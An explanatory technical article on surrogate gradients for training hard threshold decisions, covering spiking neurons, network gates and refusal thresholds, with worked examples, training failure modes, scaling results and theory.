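# Surrogate gradients for hard threshold decisions: from spiking neurons to gates and refusals in AI systems

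## Threshold decisions and why backpropagation cannot train them

A surrogate gradient is a substitute slope used to train neural networks containing hard thresholds, which are rules that output 1 when a number reaches a cutoff and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation, the usual training method, relies on how much the output of each part of a network changes when its input changes slightly. A hard threshold's output usually doesn't change at all, so training stalls. The surrogate gradient method keeps the threshold when the network computes its output, but uses the slope of a smooth curve when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the network.

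Surrogate gradients are best known from spiking neural networks, whose units imitate the all-or-nothing pulses of nerve cells. Hard thresholds also switch parts of larger AI models on and off, and some systems use one to decide whether to refuse a user's request.

### How a network learns from its errors

A neural network is a function $y = f(x, w)$ that turns an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, into an output $y$. Here $w$ stands for the network's many adjustable numbers, mostly weights that set how strongly one unit influences the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed function, called its activation function, to the total. Computing the output from the input, layer by layer, is called the forward pass.

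Training also needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that shrinks as the output approaches the desired one; the squared difference between the two is a simple choice. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope,

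$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma \nabla L,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small number called the learning rate, and then repeats the process over many examples.

Backpropagation is the procedure that finds all these slopes in one sweep. It rests on the chain rule of calculus. Take a weight $W_{ij}$ that carries the input $x_j$ into unit $i$, whose total input is $a_i$ and whose output is $y_i$. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, write its slope as a product:

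$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial a_i}\cdot\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial y_i$ is the error signal, the sensitivity of the loss to this unit's output. $\partial y_i/\partial a_i$ is the slope of the activation function, and $\partial a_i/\partial W_{ij}$ is $x_j$. A hidden unit's error signal depends on the layers after it, so the calculation, called the backward pass, starts at the loss and works back towards the input. Each unit along the way multiplies the error signal by the slope of its own activation function.

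### A step has no slope

Mathematicians call the hard threshold a step function, or Heaviside function:

$$H(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

A threshold decision compares a continuous score $s$ with a cutoff $c$ and outputs $H(s - c)$, which is 0 for scores below the cutoff and 1 for scores above it. Its derivative is therefore zero at every score except the cutoff, where it is undefined.

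A single unit with input 1, weight 0.5 and cutoff 1 shows the consequence. Its score is 0.5, so it outputs 0. If the desired output is 1, the squared error is 1, and it stays at 1 until the weight reaches 1, where it drops to 0. The slope of the error at a weight of 0.5 is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged. Suppose the step is replaced with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score minus the cutoff. The unit then outputs about 0.38 and the loss has a slope of about −0.29, so gradient descent raises the weight.

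In a larger network, the backward pass multiplies the error signal by zero at each hard threshold, so any weight that can affect the loss only through a threshold receives an update of zero. Weights downstream of the last threshold keep an ordinary gradient, so neuro4ml's *Spiking is not differentiable*, a page from an online course, slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that gradient descent will never change any parameters. Reservoir computing, an older technique, relies on this exception by training only a final readout layer and leaving the spiking part of the network fixed. According to the course, this works surprisingly well, but it leaves most of the available parameters untrained.

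Gradient-based learning is impractical for a hard threshold because the function is piecewise constant, and so mostly flat (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013, *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*). People usually say the trouble is that the step is "not differentiable", but the rectifier, $\max(0, a)$, also has an undefined derivative at its corner. Deep networks full of rectifiers still train well because the slope is 1 on one side of that corner. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network to see what changes doesn't help much. With $N$ weights, this takes about $N$ times as much computation as backpropagation, and on a flat stretch a small nudge changes nothing.

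### The spiking neuron

A spiking neuron keeps a running total called the membrane potential, named after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Each incoming spike raises or lowers the total by the weight of its connection. Between spikes, the total decays towards a resting value. If it reaches the threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and the total resets. In a small simulation by Neftci and colleagues, four input neurons feed one output neuron. Isolated input spikes raise the output neuron's potential only briefly, and it fires only when several of these rises add up.

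The membrane potential is thus a score, and at every moment the neuron fires if that score crosses a hard threshold. Training a hidden neuron requires passing the error signal back through this threshold step. In *This paper changed my life*, Goodman recalls that spiking networks were going out of fashion because they were incompatible with machine learning, until the 2019 article and its accompanying code gave researchers a ready-to-use surrogate.

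Spiking neurons can be trained with exact gradients under some conditions. If every neuron fires exactly once, its spike time varies smoothly with the weights, so one can differentiate the time instead of the decision to fire. *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Klos and Memmesheimer, 2025) uses neuron models in which spikes appear and vanish only at the end of a trial, too late to influence anything else, and shows that exact gradient descent then works. Both methods restrict how the neuron can behave and depend on spike times, so neither applies to a switch that outputs only a 0 or 1.

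### Gates and refusals have the same form

A gate determines whether another part of a model runs or contributes. *Switchable Activation Networks* (Ale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a gate to each unit of a network. The gate computes a probability $p_i(x)$ from the input, and in the deployed model it outputs 1 if $p_i(x) \ge \tau$ and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies the unit's output by the gate's output, so when the gate outputs 0, the unit contributes nothing and the model doesn't need to compute it. This is again $H(s - c)$, with $p_i(x)$ as the score $s$ and $\tau$ as the cutoff $c$.

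So is a refusal threshold. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, built a detector for models that answer questions about images. A small classifier reads some of the model's internal numbers and estimates the probability that a request is unsafe. If the estimate reaches a cutoff, which they set at 0.4, the system sends back a fixed refusal. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put the switch inside a language model. They measure how well the model's internal state lines up with a direction typical of, say, harmful prompts, and if the similarity exceeds a cutoff they add a vector to that state that induces refusal. They call the switch "a simple step function". (Their version fires above the cutoff and not at it, and in some layers it fires below. Neither detail alters the flatness.)

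These thresholds share a formula, but they don't all pose the same training problem. A spiking neuron or a gate sits in the middle of a network. The training data don't give the right output for it, so the error signal must pass through the step. Yang and colleagues' detector sits at the end, and their data label each request safe or unsafe, so they could train the classifier using its smooth probability and choose the cutoff afterwards on validation data. Lee and colleagues updated no weights and found the cutoff by grid search, trying a range of values. A refusal threshold can therefore have exactly the same form as a spike and need no surrogate gradient.

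### Hard-forward and soft-forward training

When the error signal must pass through a step function, engineers can smooth the step in either of two places, and their choice determines what the training results are evidence of.

In hard-forward training the forward pass makes the real decision, 0 or 1, and the loss measures the result of that decision. Only the backward pass uses a substitute: the derivative of a smooth curve, the surrogate derivative, takes the place of the step's zero. The direction that then comes out of the chain rule is the surrogate gradient. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, train networks of Boolean operations such as AND and OR in this way, and their formula for a unit's output shows the trick in one line:

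$$h = h_{\text{soft}} + \text{stopgrad}(h_{\text{hard}} - h_{\text{soft}})$$

In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel, leaving the hard output. In the backward pass, the stopgrad instruction makes the software treat the bracket as a constant, so only the slope of the soft output remains. Because the same circuit is used in training and deployment, it loses no accuracy when training ends. However, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) stress in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that the update is not the gradient of the loss or, in general, of any function.

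Soft-forward training uses the smooth curve in the forward pass too, so a neuron can emit 0.6 of a spike. The gradient is then exact, but only for what Nicholson (2026), in *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, calls an auxiliary model. Deployment restores the hard step, so the deployed function differs from the one that training optimised. According to Nicholson, this does harm when many membrane potentials lie close to the threshold, because their intermediate outputs must all become 0 or 1 and the discrepancies build up over time steps and layers. The transfer gap is the smooth model's performance minus the hard model's. Work on logic gate networks calls it the discretization gap.

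There has been some disagreement about what closes it. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, cut the gap in logic gate networks by 98% by adding random noise to the choice of gate and using hard choices in the forward pass. They credited the noise, which on their account steers training towards smoother regions of the loss. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, separated the two ingredients by training with and without noise and with soft and hard forward passes. On a version of the MNIST handwritten digits, the largest gaps were:

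| Forward pass | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Soft mixture of gates | 24% | 40% |
| Hard choice of one gate | 0% | 1% |

Noise alone made matters worse, so the hard forward pass seems to be what helps. In what Kim calls hedging, a soft unit can blend a gate that outputs 0 with one that outputs 1 to get a useful 0.5, but deployment keeps only one of the gates, and neither is useful alone. A zero gap does not guarantee a good model. With noise and a badly chosen setting for the backward pass, accuracy under hard-forward training fell from about 98% to about 50%.

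A soft-forward gap may not show up in the training record. *Ternary Vision Encoders Without the Straight-Through Estimator* (2026) describes a soft model that trains well while the deployed discrete model fails to track it, with no sign of the problem in the training curve. Its remedy includes running the hard version every four steps and penalising disagreement between the two. Ale and colleagues, who describe both soft and hard forward passes for their gates, give a concrete case. A soft gate only scales a unit down, and later layers that normalise their inputs often undo the scaling. Validation accuracy can then look nearly perfect even though very few gates are above the cutoff. Measuring how the model will behave when deployed requires a test that fully shuts every gate below the cutoff.

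### From the perceptron to gates

The idea of substituting a derivative is older than backpropagation. Yin and colleagues trace it to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s, a single layer of threshold units whose learning rule in effect treats the step as the identity function, with a slope of 1. In the 1980s the field moved from hard thresholds to sigmoid units, which backpropagation could train. Geoffrey Hinton revived the identity substitution for networks with several layers in a 2012 lecture, and a year later Bengio and colleagues studied it as a way to train gates, under the name "straight-through estimator". They gave each of 2,000 hidden units its own gate, aimed to have about 10% of the gates open for any image, and tested several training methods on MNIST. The straight-through gates had the lowest test error, 1.39%, against 1.60% for the best conventional baseline. This work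 on gates came six years before the article that popularised surrogate gradients for spiking networks.

During training in that experiment, the gates opened at random, with a probability that the network computed. For testing, Bengio and colleagues switched to a fixed cutoff. The natural choice of 0.5 opened the wrong share of gates, so they tuned a new cutoff to restore the 10%. This was an early example of a deployed rule differing from the trained one, even though the forward pass had used hard decisions throughout training.

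### What an audit has to establish

Auditing a threshold means finding out which inputs make the deployed hard function output 1 and how close those inputs are to the cutoff. Hard-forward training helps because its accuracy figures are measured on the real decision. Those figures hold only for the data they were measured on, and only while the cutoff and the rule around it stay the same. Soft-forward figures are measured on a different function, so an auditor has to put the hard step back before measuring anything.

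The output of a threshold decision does not show how close the score was to the cutoff, so this distance, called the margin, must be measured separately. With a refusal cutoff of 0.4, requests that score 0.41 and 0.97 are both refused, but a slight change of wording might let the first one through. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of refusals across languages, found that ambiguity near the boundary contributes to both missed and needless refusals. Raw margins cannot be compared directly between models because different models use different scales for their scores.

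## Training a spiking neuron with a surrogate gradient

The spiking neuron described earlier is called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and it is the standard model in this work. Its membrane potential carries over from one moment to the next, which affects both the training procedure and the ways training fails.

### The neuron in discrete time

A simulation advances in short time steps, numbered $n$. Neftci and colleagues describe neuron $i$ with three equations:

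$$I_i[n+1] = \alpha I_i[n] + \sum_j W_{ij} S_j^{\text{in}}[n] + \sum_j V_{ij} S_j[n]$$

$$U_i[n+1] = \beta U_i[n] + I_i[n] - S_i[n]$$

$$S_i[n] = H(U_i[n] - 1)$$

The synaptic current $I_i$ is the input that arrives through the neuron's connections. $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the layer below, whose spikes are $S_j^{\text{in}}$. $V_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the same layer, and many networks leave these connections out. The membrane potential $U_i$ is scaled so that its resting value is 0 and the cutoff is 1. The neuron's output $S_i$ is 1 for a spike and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is the step function.

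The factors $\alpha = e^{-\Delta t/\tau_{\text{syn}}}$ and $\beta = e^{-\Delta t/\tau_{\text{mem}}}$ make the neuron leaky. $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step, and the time constants $\tau_{\text{syn}}$ and $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ set how slowly the current and the potential fade. In *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, Zenke and Vogels (2021) used 5 milliseconds for $\tau_{\text{syn}}$ and 10 milliseconds for $\tau_{\text{mem}}$. With a time step of 1 millisecond, the current would keep about 82% of its value from one step to the next, and the potential about 90%.

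The last term of the second equation is the reset, which subtracts 1 from the potential after a spike. Zenke and Vogels instead reset the potential to 0, which discards any excess over the cutoff.

Because $U_i[n+1]$ depends on $U_i[n]$, the network is recurrent even when every $V_{ij}$ is zero. Engineers train recurrent networks by unrolling them: they treat each time step as another layer, with the same weights in every copy, and run backpropagation from the last step to the first. This is backpropagation through time. A weight influences the loss at the step where the network uses it and at every later step, so its slope is a double sum,

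$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t \sum_{s \le t} \frac{\partial L[t]}{\partial W[s]},$$

where $L[t]$ is the loss at step $t$ and $W[s]$ is the weight as used at step $s$. The computer has to store every neuron's state at every step, so memory use grows with the number of neurons times the number of steps. The leak also weakens the error signal on its way back. With $\beta = 0.9$, only about 0.5% of it survives 50 steps through the membrane potential.

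### The procedure

Surrogate gradient training changes one function in this scheme. In the pseudocode below, `h` is the surrogate derivative, and `stopgrad` again marks a constant.

```
define spike(u):
    forward:   return 1 if u >= 1, else 0
    backward:  multiply the error signal by h(u - 1)

for each batch of training examples:
    I, U, S = 0, 0, 0
    for n = 1 to T:
        U = beta * U + I - stopgrad(S)    # leak, input, reset
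        I = alpha * I + W * x[n]          # incoming spikes
        S = spike(U)                      # hard decision
        store S
    L = loss computed from the stored spikes
    G = backpropagate L through all T steps
    W = W - learning_rate * G
```

This is hard-forward training, and `G` is the surrogate gradient.

A single unit is small enough to follow by hand. Let it have input 1, weight $w = 0.8$, cutoff 1 and target output 1, with no leak and only one time step. Its potential is $u = w$ and its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(S-1)^2$. The unit is silent, so the loss is 0.5, and the true gradient is 0. For the surrogate derivative, take

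$$h(u-1) = \frac{1}{(10\,|u-1|+1)^2}.$$

At $u = 0.8$ this is $1/3^2$, or 0.111. The error signal is $S - 1 = -1$ and the input is 1, so the surrogate gradient is −0.111. With a learning rate of 1, the weight rises by 0.111.

| Pass | Weight | Output | Loss | Surrogate derivative | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.911 |
| 2 | 0.911 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.280 | 1.191 |
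| 3 | 1.191 | 1 | 0 | 0.118 | 1.191 |

The first update brought the unit closer to firing but changed neither its output nor its loss, so the loss alone would not have shown this progress. On the third pass, the error signal is zero. It multiplies the surrogate derivative, so the gradient is also zero and the weight doesn't change. The final margin of 0.191 merely reflects the step size, since this loss doesn't decrease when a firing unit moves further from the cutoff.

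### Shape and slope

The surrogate derivative in this example comes from the fast sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is quick to compute. Other shapes are also common. In the table, $x$ is the potential minus the cutoff, and $k$, usually called the slope, sets how sharply the derivative narrows around the cutoff.

| Shape | $h(x)$ | Peak | Value at $x=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sigmoid, $k=10$ | $1/(k\lvert x\rvert+1)^2$ | 1 | 0.111 |
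| Sigmoid, $k=10$ | $s(1-s)$, with $s=1/(1+e^{-kx})$ | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| Piecewise linear, $k=10$ | $\max(0,\,1-k\lvert x\rvert)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Arctangent | $\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(\pi x)^2}$ | 0.318 | 0.228 |

With the piecewise linear curve, the unit in the example would never have learned, because it started more than 0.1 from the cutoff. The arctangent is the default in snnTorch, a software library for spiking networks. In the library's tutorial, *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021) recommend the arctangent as a starting point but admit, "We have no idea why it works so well."

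Earlier studies had used different surrogates on different problems, so it was unclear how much the choice mattered. Zenke and Vogels compared them on one task. They generated ten classes of spike pattern, with 1,000 examples per class, and used 800 of each for training. In every pattern, each of 20 input neurons fired exactly once within 50 milliseconds, so a network had to use the timing of spikes rather than their number. They made the task hard enough that a network without a hidden layer failed. They kept the data and the initial weights fixed, and varied the surrogate's shape, its slope and the learning rate.

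The fast sigmoid, the sigmoid and the piecewise linear curve all reached about the same best accuracy, but the fast sigmoid worked over the widest range of slopes and the piecewise linear curve over the narrowest. That narrow range is consistent with the piecewise linear curve returning exactly zero for some inputs. Steeper curves are closer to the step's real derivative but brought no clear benefit.

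The fast sigmoid did fail with $k = 0$, which makes it a constant 1. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of a network with no hidden layer. This constant is the identity form of the straight-through estimator, which had worked well for Bengio and colleagues' gates. For these spiking neurons, though, the surrogate had to depend on how far the potential was from the cutoff.

The robustness held for other data sets. Using the fast sigmoid with $k = 10$, Zenke and Vogels reached 98.3% accuracy on MNIST after converting each pixel's brightness into a spike time. On a set of spoken commands with 35 classes, networks with connections between neurons in the same layer reached 85.3%, compared with 70% without them. All of these tests used supervised classification and fairly small networks, and the results are purely empirical.

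The surrogate's slope mattered more when networks learned control by trial and error. Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, trained spiking controllers for a small quadrotor drone with fast-sigmoid surrogates, using slopes up to 100. The slope barely mattered when the network learned by imitating recorded flights. When it learned from rewards for its own flying, shallow slopes, or slopes that changed during training, improved performance by a factor of 2.1. Networks trained with slopes that steepened over time, or as the reward rose, reached a set level of reward in 4.5 times fewer epochs than those trained with steep fixed slopes.

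To see why, they measured the updates in a network with four layers of 64 neurons. A shallow curve gives a useful value to neurons far from the cutoff, so more of the error signal reaches the earlier layers, but the direction of the updates becomes less accurate. They compared each update with a reference using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For shallow slopes, the similarity fell towards 0 as the error signal passed back through more layers, and the updates furthest back became, in their words, "essentially random".

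That comparison used a surrogate with a slope of 100 as its reference, because the true gradient is zero in the hidden layers, so the figures measure how far two surrogates disagree. Van den Berghe and colleagues think the randomness helps the drone explore, much as deliberate noise does in other reinforcement learning methods. That is plausible, but changing the slope alters both the size and the direction of the updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The adaptive slope doesn't explain the study's largest result, an average return of 400 against −200 or worse for rival methods, because every method in that comparison used it. The winner also had a second controller to keep the drone in the air early in training.

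The surrogate is used only during training, but it affects the weights that the deployed network uses. *Surrogates, Spikes, and Sparsity* (2026) examines this effect on hardware, where the choice of surrogate affects how often neurons fire and therefore how efficiently the chip runs.

### Scale and the reset

The height of the surrogate derivative affected training far more than its shape. The fast sigmoid above peaks at 1 whatever its slope, while the real derivative of a step is infinitely high at the cutoff. Zenke and Vogels also tried a version multiplied by $k$, which peaks at $k$ and approaches the real derivative as $k$ grows. This scaled version trained as well as the original when the error signal could not pass through the reset or the sideways connections. Letting the signal pass through the reset reduced accuracy, more so in deeper networks. Letting it pass through the sideways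 connections reduced accuracy to chance, even with a single hidden layer.

The second neuron equation shows how the damage arises. If the backward pass includes the reset, then each step back in time multiplies the error signal by

$$\frac{\partial U[n+1]}{\partial U[n]} = \beta - h(U[n]-1).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and a surrogate that peaks at 1, this factor lies between −0.1 and 0.9, so the signal cannot grow. With a peak of 10, a neuron at the cutoff has a factor of −9.1, and five such steps in a row multiply the signal by about −62,000. Treating the reset as a constant removes $h$ from the factor, leaving only $\beta$. The `stopgrad` in the pseudocode does this, and snnTorch does it automatically. Neftci and colleagues report better results when the reset term is dropped from the gradient.

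*SpikeOPD* (2026), a method for training a spiking language model to imitate an ordinary one, keeps the reset in the backward pass and controls the factor by limiting the surrogate's height and unrolling only four time steps. Its stability bounds apply to a neuron's own loop through time. They don't stop the signal from vanishing or limit its growth from layer to layer.

The error signal can also grow as it passes back through the layers. The derivative of a sigmoid with slope 10 peaks at 2.5, so ignoring the weights, ten layers could amplify the signal by up to 2.5^10, or about 9,500. For this reason, *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a spiking language model, uses an arctangent-shaped curve capped at 1. Zenke and Vogels also used a sigmoid surrogate with slope 10, but they left out the factor of 10 in front of the derivative, so theirs peaks at 0.25 and shrinks the signal.

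The name and slope of a surrogate therefore don't determine its height. The arctangent surrogate has a peak height of 0.318 in snnTorch and 1 in SymbolicLight V1. In SEW ResNet, an image network whose formula appears in the review *Direct training high-performance deep spiking neural networks*, the peak height is half the slope setting, so steepening the curve also makes it taller. Anyone reproducing a result needs the full formula. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) points out that the best setting also depends on the time constants, the amount of spiking and the initial weights, so even the full formula may not transfer well.

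Training the cutoff as well as the weights adds a complication. For a positive cutoff $c$, the rules $H(U-c)$ and $H(U/c-1)$ produce identical spikes in the forward pass, but networks that use them can learn differently because their surrogate gradients differ. The chain rule adds a factor of $1/c$ to the second gradient. At a cutoff of 2, the second gradient's curve is twice as wide and half as high as the first's. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) sorts existing methods into absolute-scale and relative-scale families on this basis.

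### Silent neurons and other failures

Eshraghian and colleagues name neurons that don't fire as one of the most common reasons a spiking network fails to train. A silent neuron sends nothing to the next layer, so its outgoing weights receive no update. Its incoming weights are a different matter. Suppose a neuron receives an input spike $S_{\text{in}}$ through the weight $W_{\text{in}}$ and passes its output on through $W_{\text{out}}$. Up to the error term, the surrogate gradient for $W_{\text{in}}$ is

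$$W_{\text{out}} \cdot h(U-1) \cdot S_{\text{in}}.$$

A silent neuron can still learn to fire if its inputs fire and its potential comes close enough to the cutoff for $h$ to matter, because this formula doesn't contain the neuron's output. The unit in the worked example learned this way. Eshraghian and colleagues, whose formula this is, nevertheless conclude that a neuron that never fires is stuck forever. It is stuck if the layer below is silent too, and stuck in practice if $h$ is tiny. For a neuron resting at 0, the fast sigmoid gives an $h$ of about 0.008 with a slope of 10 and about 0.0001 with a slope of 100.

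The quickest remedy is to lower the cutoff in the quiet layers, which Eshraghian and colleagues say they do "all the time". Zenke and Vogels instead added a penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(0,\ \nu-\zeta_i)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons in the layer, $\zeta_i$ is how many spikes neuron $i$ fired, $\nu$ is the minimum wanted and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes each quiet neuron to fire more. Its own gradient also runs through the surrogate, however, so it has little grip on a neuron far below the cutoff.

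Neurons can also fire too much. In Zenke and Vogels' networks without any penalty, hidden neurons often fired 500 times in a trial, the most the simulation allowed. A second penalty, on high activity, usually cut the number of spikes about a hundredfold before accuracy fell noticeably. Performance collapsed when the number of spikes dropped below a critical level, which for the ten-class timing task was about 36 per input across the whole hidden layer.

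In *NeuronSpark*, a paper on language models, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that early in training their neurons either fired at nearly every token (a word or piece of a word), which made the layer's output constant, or hardly fired at all. They attribute this to the fixed threshold, because a punctuation mark and a noun need different treatment. They instead compute each neuron's decay, gain and threshold from the current token, and versions without this feature failed to train stably. Eshraghian and colleagues had reported that learnable thresholds don't help, but they meant one learned value per neuron, which cannot adapt from token to token. The evidence for computing these values per token comes from a single training recipe, so other fixes may exist.

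When updates vanish, the neurons fire normally, unlike those in a silent network, but the updates shrink towards zero in the layers furthest from the output or for inputs far in the past. When updates explode, they grow until the loss jumps around or becomes infinite. A flat loss curve can mean that the network is silent, that its updates are vanishing, or that it is making hidden progress, as in the one-unit example. Recording the firing rate and the size of the update in each layer is usually enough to tell these cases apart.

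### Exact gradients from spike times

Methods that differentiate the time of a spike, mentioned earlier, need no surrogate. If a neuron's potential reaches the cutoff at time $t^*$, then $U(t^*, w) = 1$, and differentiating this equation gives

$$\frac{dt^*}{dw} = -\frac{\partial U/\partial w}{\partial U/\partial t}.$$

A larger excitatory weight charges the neuron faster, so the spike comes earlier. The method works poorly when the potential barely reaches the cutoff, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero and the gradient explodes. It also fails when the neuron doesn't spike, because there is no spike time $t^*$ to differentiate.

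SpikeProp introduced this approach in 2002. It used a linear approximation near the spike and required each hidden neuron to fire exactly once per trial. EventProp allows several spikes and gives exact gradients for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Zenke and Vogels still described this extension as pending in 2021. *Efficient Event-based Delay Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that EventProp's forward pass saves the time of every spike. The backward pass then runs a second set of equations from the end of the trial to the start, tracking how much each neuron contributed to the loss, and adds to the weight gradients only at the saved times. Since spikes are rare, this takes much less memory than storing every potential at every step. The paper also extends the method to learn the delays between neurons.

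EventProp has been less convenient because its backward equations must be derived by hand, whereas surrogate gradients let a user write the forward simulation and leave the rest to standard software (*ADSEQ*, 2025). Newer work is making exact gradients easier to use. Eventax, the framework in *Training event-based neural networks with exact gradients via Differentiable ODE Solving* (2026), obtains them for any neuron model that a user can write as differential equations. *Bullet Trains* (2026) speeds up exact training by running it in parallel. It also shows that a simulation with 1-millisecond steps gets the spike time wrong at nearly every weight value, which matters for tasks that depend on fine timing.

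Eshraghian and colleagues nevertheless found that spike-time methods are generally worse at minimising the loss than surrogate gradients. They guess that the error signal has too few routes back to the weights when it can travel only through actual spikes. With surrogate gradients, the signal also reaches neurons that nearly fired, but the weight updates are biased.

### How large the networks are in 2026

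Surrogate-trained spiking networks for vision now have more than 100 layers. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), one called QKFormer correctly classifies 85.65% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. It has about 65 million parameters and is about as accurate as modest non-spiking networks of similar size.

Tang and colleagues trained NeuronSpark, a spiking language model with about 1.1 billion parameters, from random initial weights on 2.1 billion tokens, stopping when their rented computing time ran out. In October 2026, Saunders, Ren and He used an arctangent surrogate to train models with up to 2.44 billion parameters on up to 7.1 billion tokens (*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*).

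They also measured how much spiking raises the loss, the model's prediction error in nats. At each of four computing budgets, they trained a spiking model, a non-spiking model with the same recurrent design, and a Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and compared the lowest loss each could reach. The non-spiking recurrent model's loss was about 0.16 nats higher than the Transformer's at every budget. Spiking added another 0.34 nats at the smallest budget and 0.23 at the largest, which had about 33 times the computing power. This means spiking raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, by about 40% at the smallest budget and about 25% at the largest. The 2.44-billion-parameter model used ten times more computing power than the largest of these budgets, and its loss was within 0.03 nats of the predicted value. It had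 no non-spiking counterpart, so it is unknown whether the effect of spiking keeps shrinking.

Developers have made still larger spiking models by converting existing language models and continuing their training, rather than training from scratch. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents two such models, with 7 and 76 billion parameters. Its 5-billion-parameter successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), started from the Transformer Qwen3-4B and needed under 7,000 GPU hours. Its developers, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, argue that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training, because their step-by-step dynamics are hard to run in parallel and their spikes carry too little information for stable optimisation. They simplify the neuron, round its activations to whole numbers and expand those numbers into spikes when the model runs. Saunders and colleagues showed that models with conventional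 neurons can be trained at a few billion parameters, though they used far less computation than the $10^{21}$ to $10^{24}$ operations they cite for the best-known scaling study of ordinary Transformers.

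## What a surrogate gradient does and does not guarantee

Surrogate gradients work well in practice, but that success doesn't explain what the updates are or where they lead. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, found that surrogate gradients match true derivatives exactly for a single noisy unit. They are a biased approximation in layers of noisy units, and a rougher one in the noiseless networks that engineers usually train.

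### One noisy unit

Suppose a unit fires at random, with a probability that rises with its potential $u$:

$$p = \sigma_\beta(u-c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u-c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the cutoff and $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability rises around it. A unit just below the cutoff sometimes fires, and a unit just above it sometimes stays silent, which neuroscientists call escape noise. As $\beta$ grows, the unit's behavior approaches a hard threshold. Equivalently, the unit has a hard threshold, but the cutoff shifts by a random amount on every trial.

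Any single output is still 0 or 1, but the average over many trials is $p$, which changes smoothly with the weights. For a weight $w_i$ with input $x_i$,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[y]}{\partial w_i} = \sigma'_\beta(u-c)\, x_i.$$

A surrogate derivative taken from a sigmoid has the same formula. If the surrogate matches the noise in shape and steepness, it equals the exact derivative of the unit's expected output. With $\beta = 10$, for example, a unit 0.2 below its cutoff fires in about 12% of trials, and raising its potential by 0.01 increases that rate by about one percentage point.

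For a noisy unit, the surrogate derivative is therefore the rate at which the probability of firing changes with the score. A noiseless unit at the same potential has the same surrogate derivative, but its weights may receive a different update because the error signal depends on whether the unit fired.

Researchers already knew of this match for single units and shallow networks. The match doesn't determine which noise to assume, but choosing the noise also determines the surrogate, so there is one arbitrary choice instead of two.

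### Layers of noisy units

Averaging is harder in a layered network. Backpropagation multiplies slopes layer by layer, but the product of the average slopes generally differs from the average of their product, because a spike in one layer changes the potentials in the next and the slopes are therefore not independent. Nudging a weight and comparing the average outputs over many runs would avoid this problem, but random variation between runs soon swamps the effect of a small nudge, and every weight would need its own set of runs.

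Gygax and Zenke instead used stochastic automatic differentiation, a method for differentiating programs that make random discrete choices. It tracks how likely an outcome is to flip when its probability changes slightly. If a unit stayed silent and $p$ rises by a tiny amount $dp$, the unit now fires with probability $dp/(1-p)$. If it fired and $p$ falls by $dp$, it now stays silent with probability $dp/p$. The flip rates are $1/(1-p)$ and $1/p$. The method allows a weighted combination of the two cases, and weights of $1-p$ for the first and $p$ for the second give a derivative of exactly 1 whether or not the unit fired.

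The backward pass can therefore treat the output as if it were the probability $p$. Theslope of $p$ with respect to the potential is then the matched surrogate derivative. Applying this derivative at every layer, with the spikes from one forward pass, gives the ordinary surrogate gradient, known formally in this theory as a smoothed stochastic derivative.

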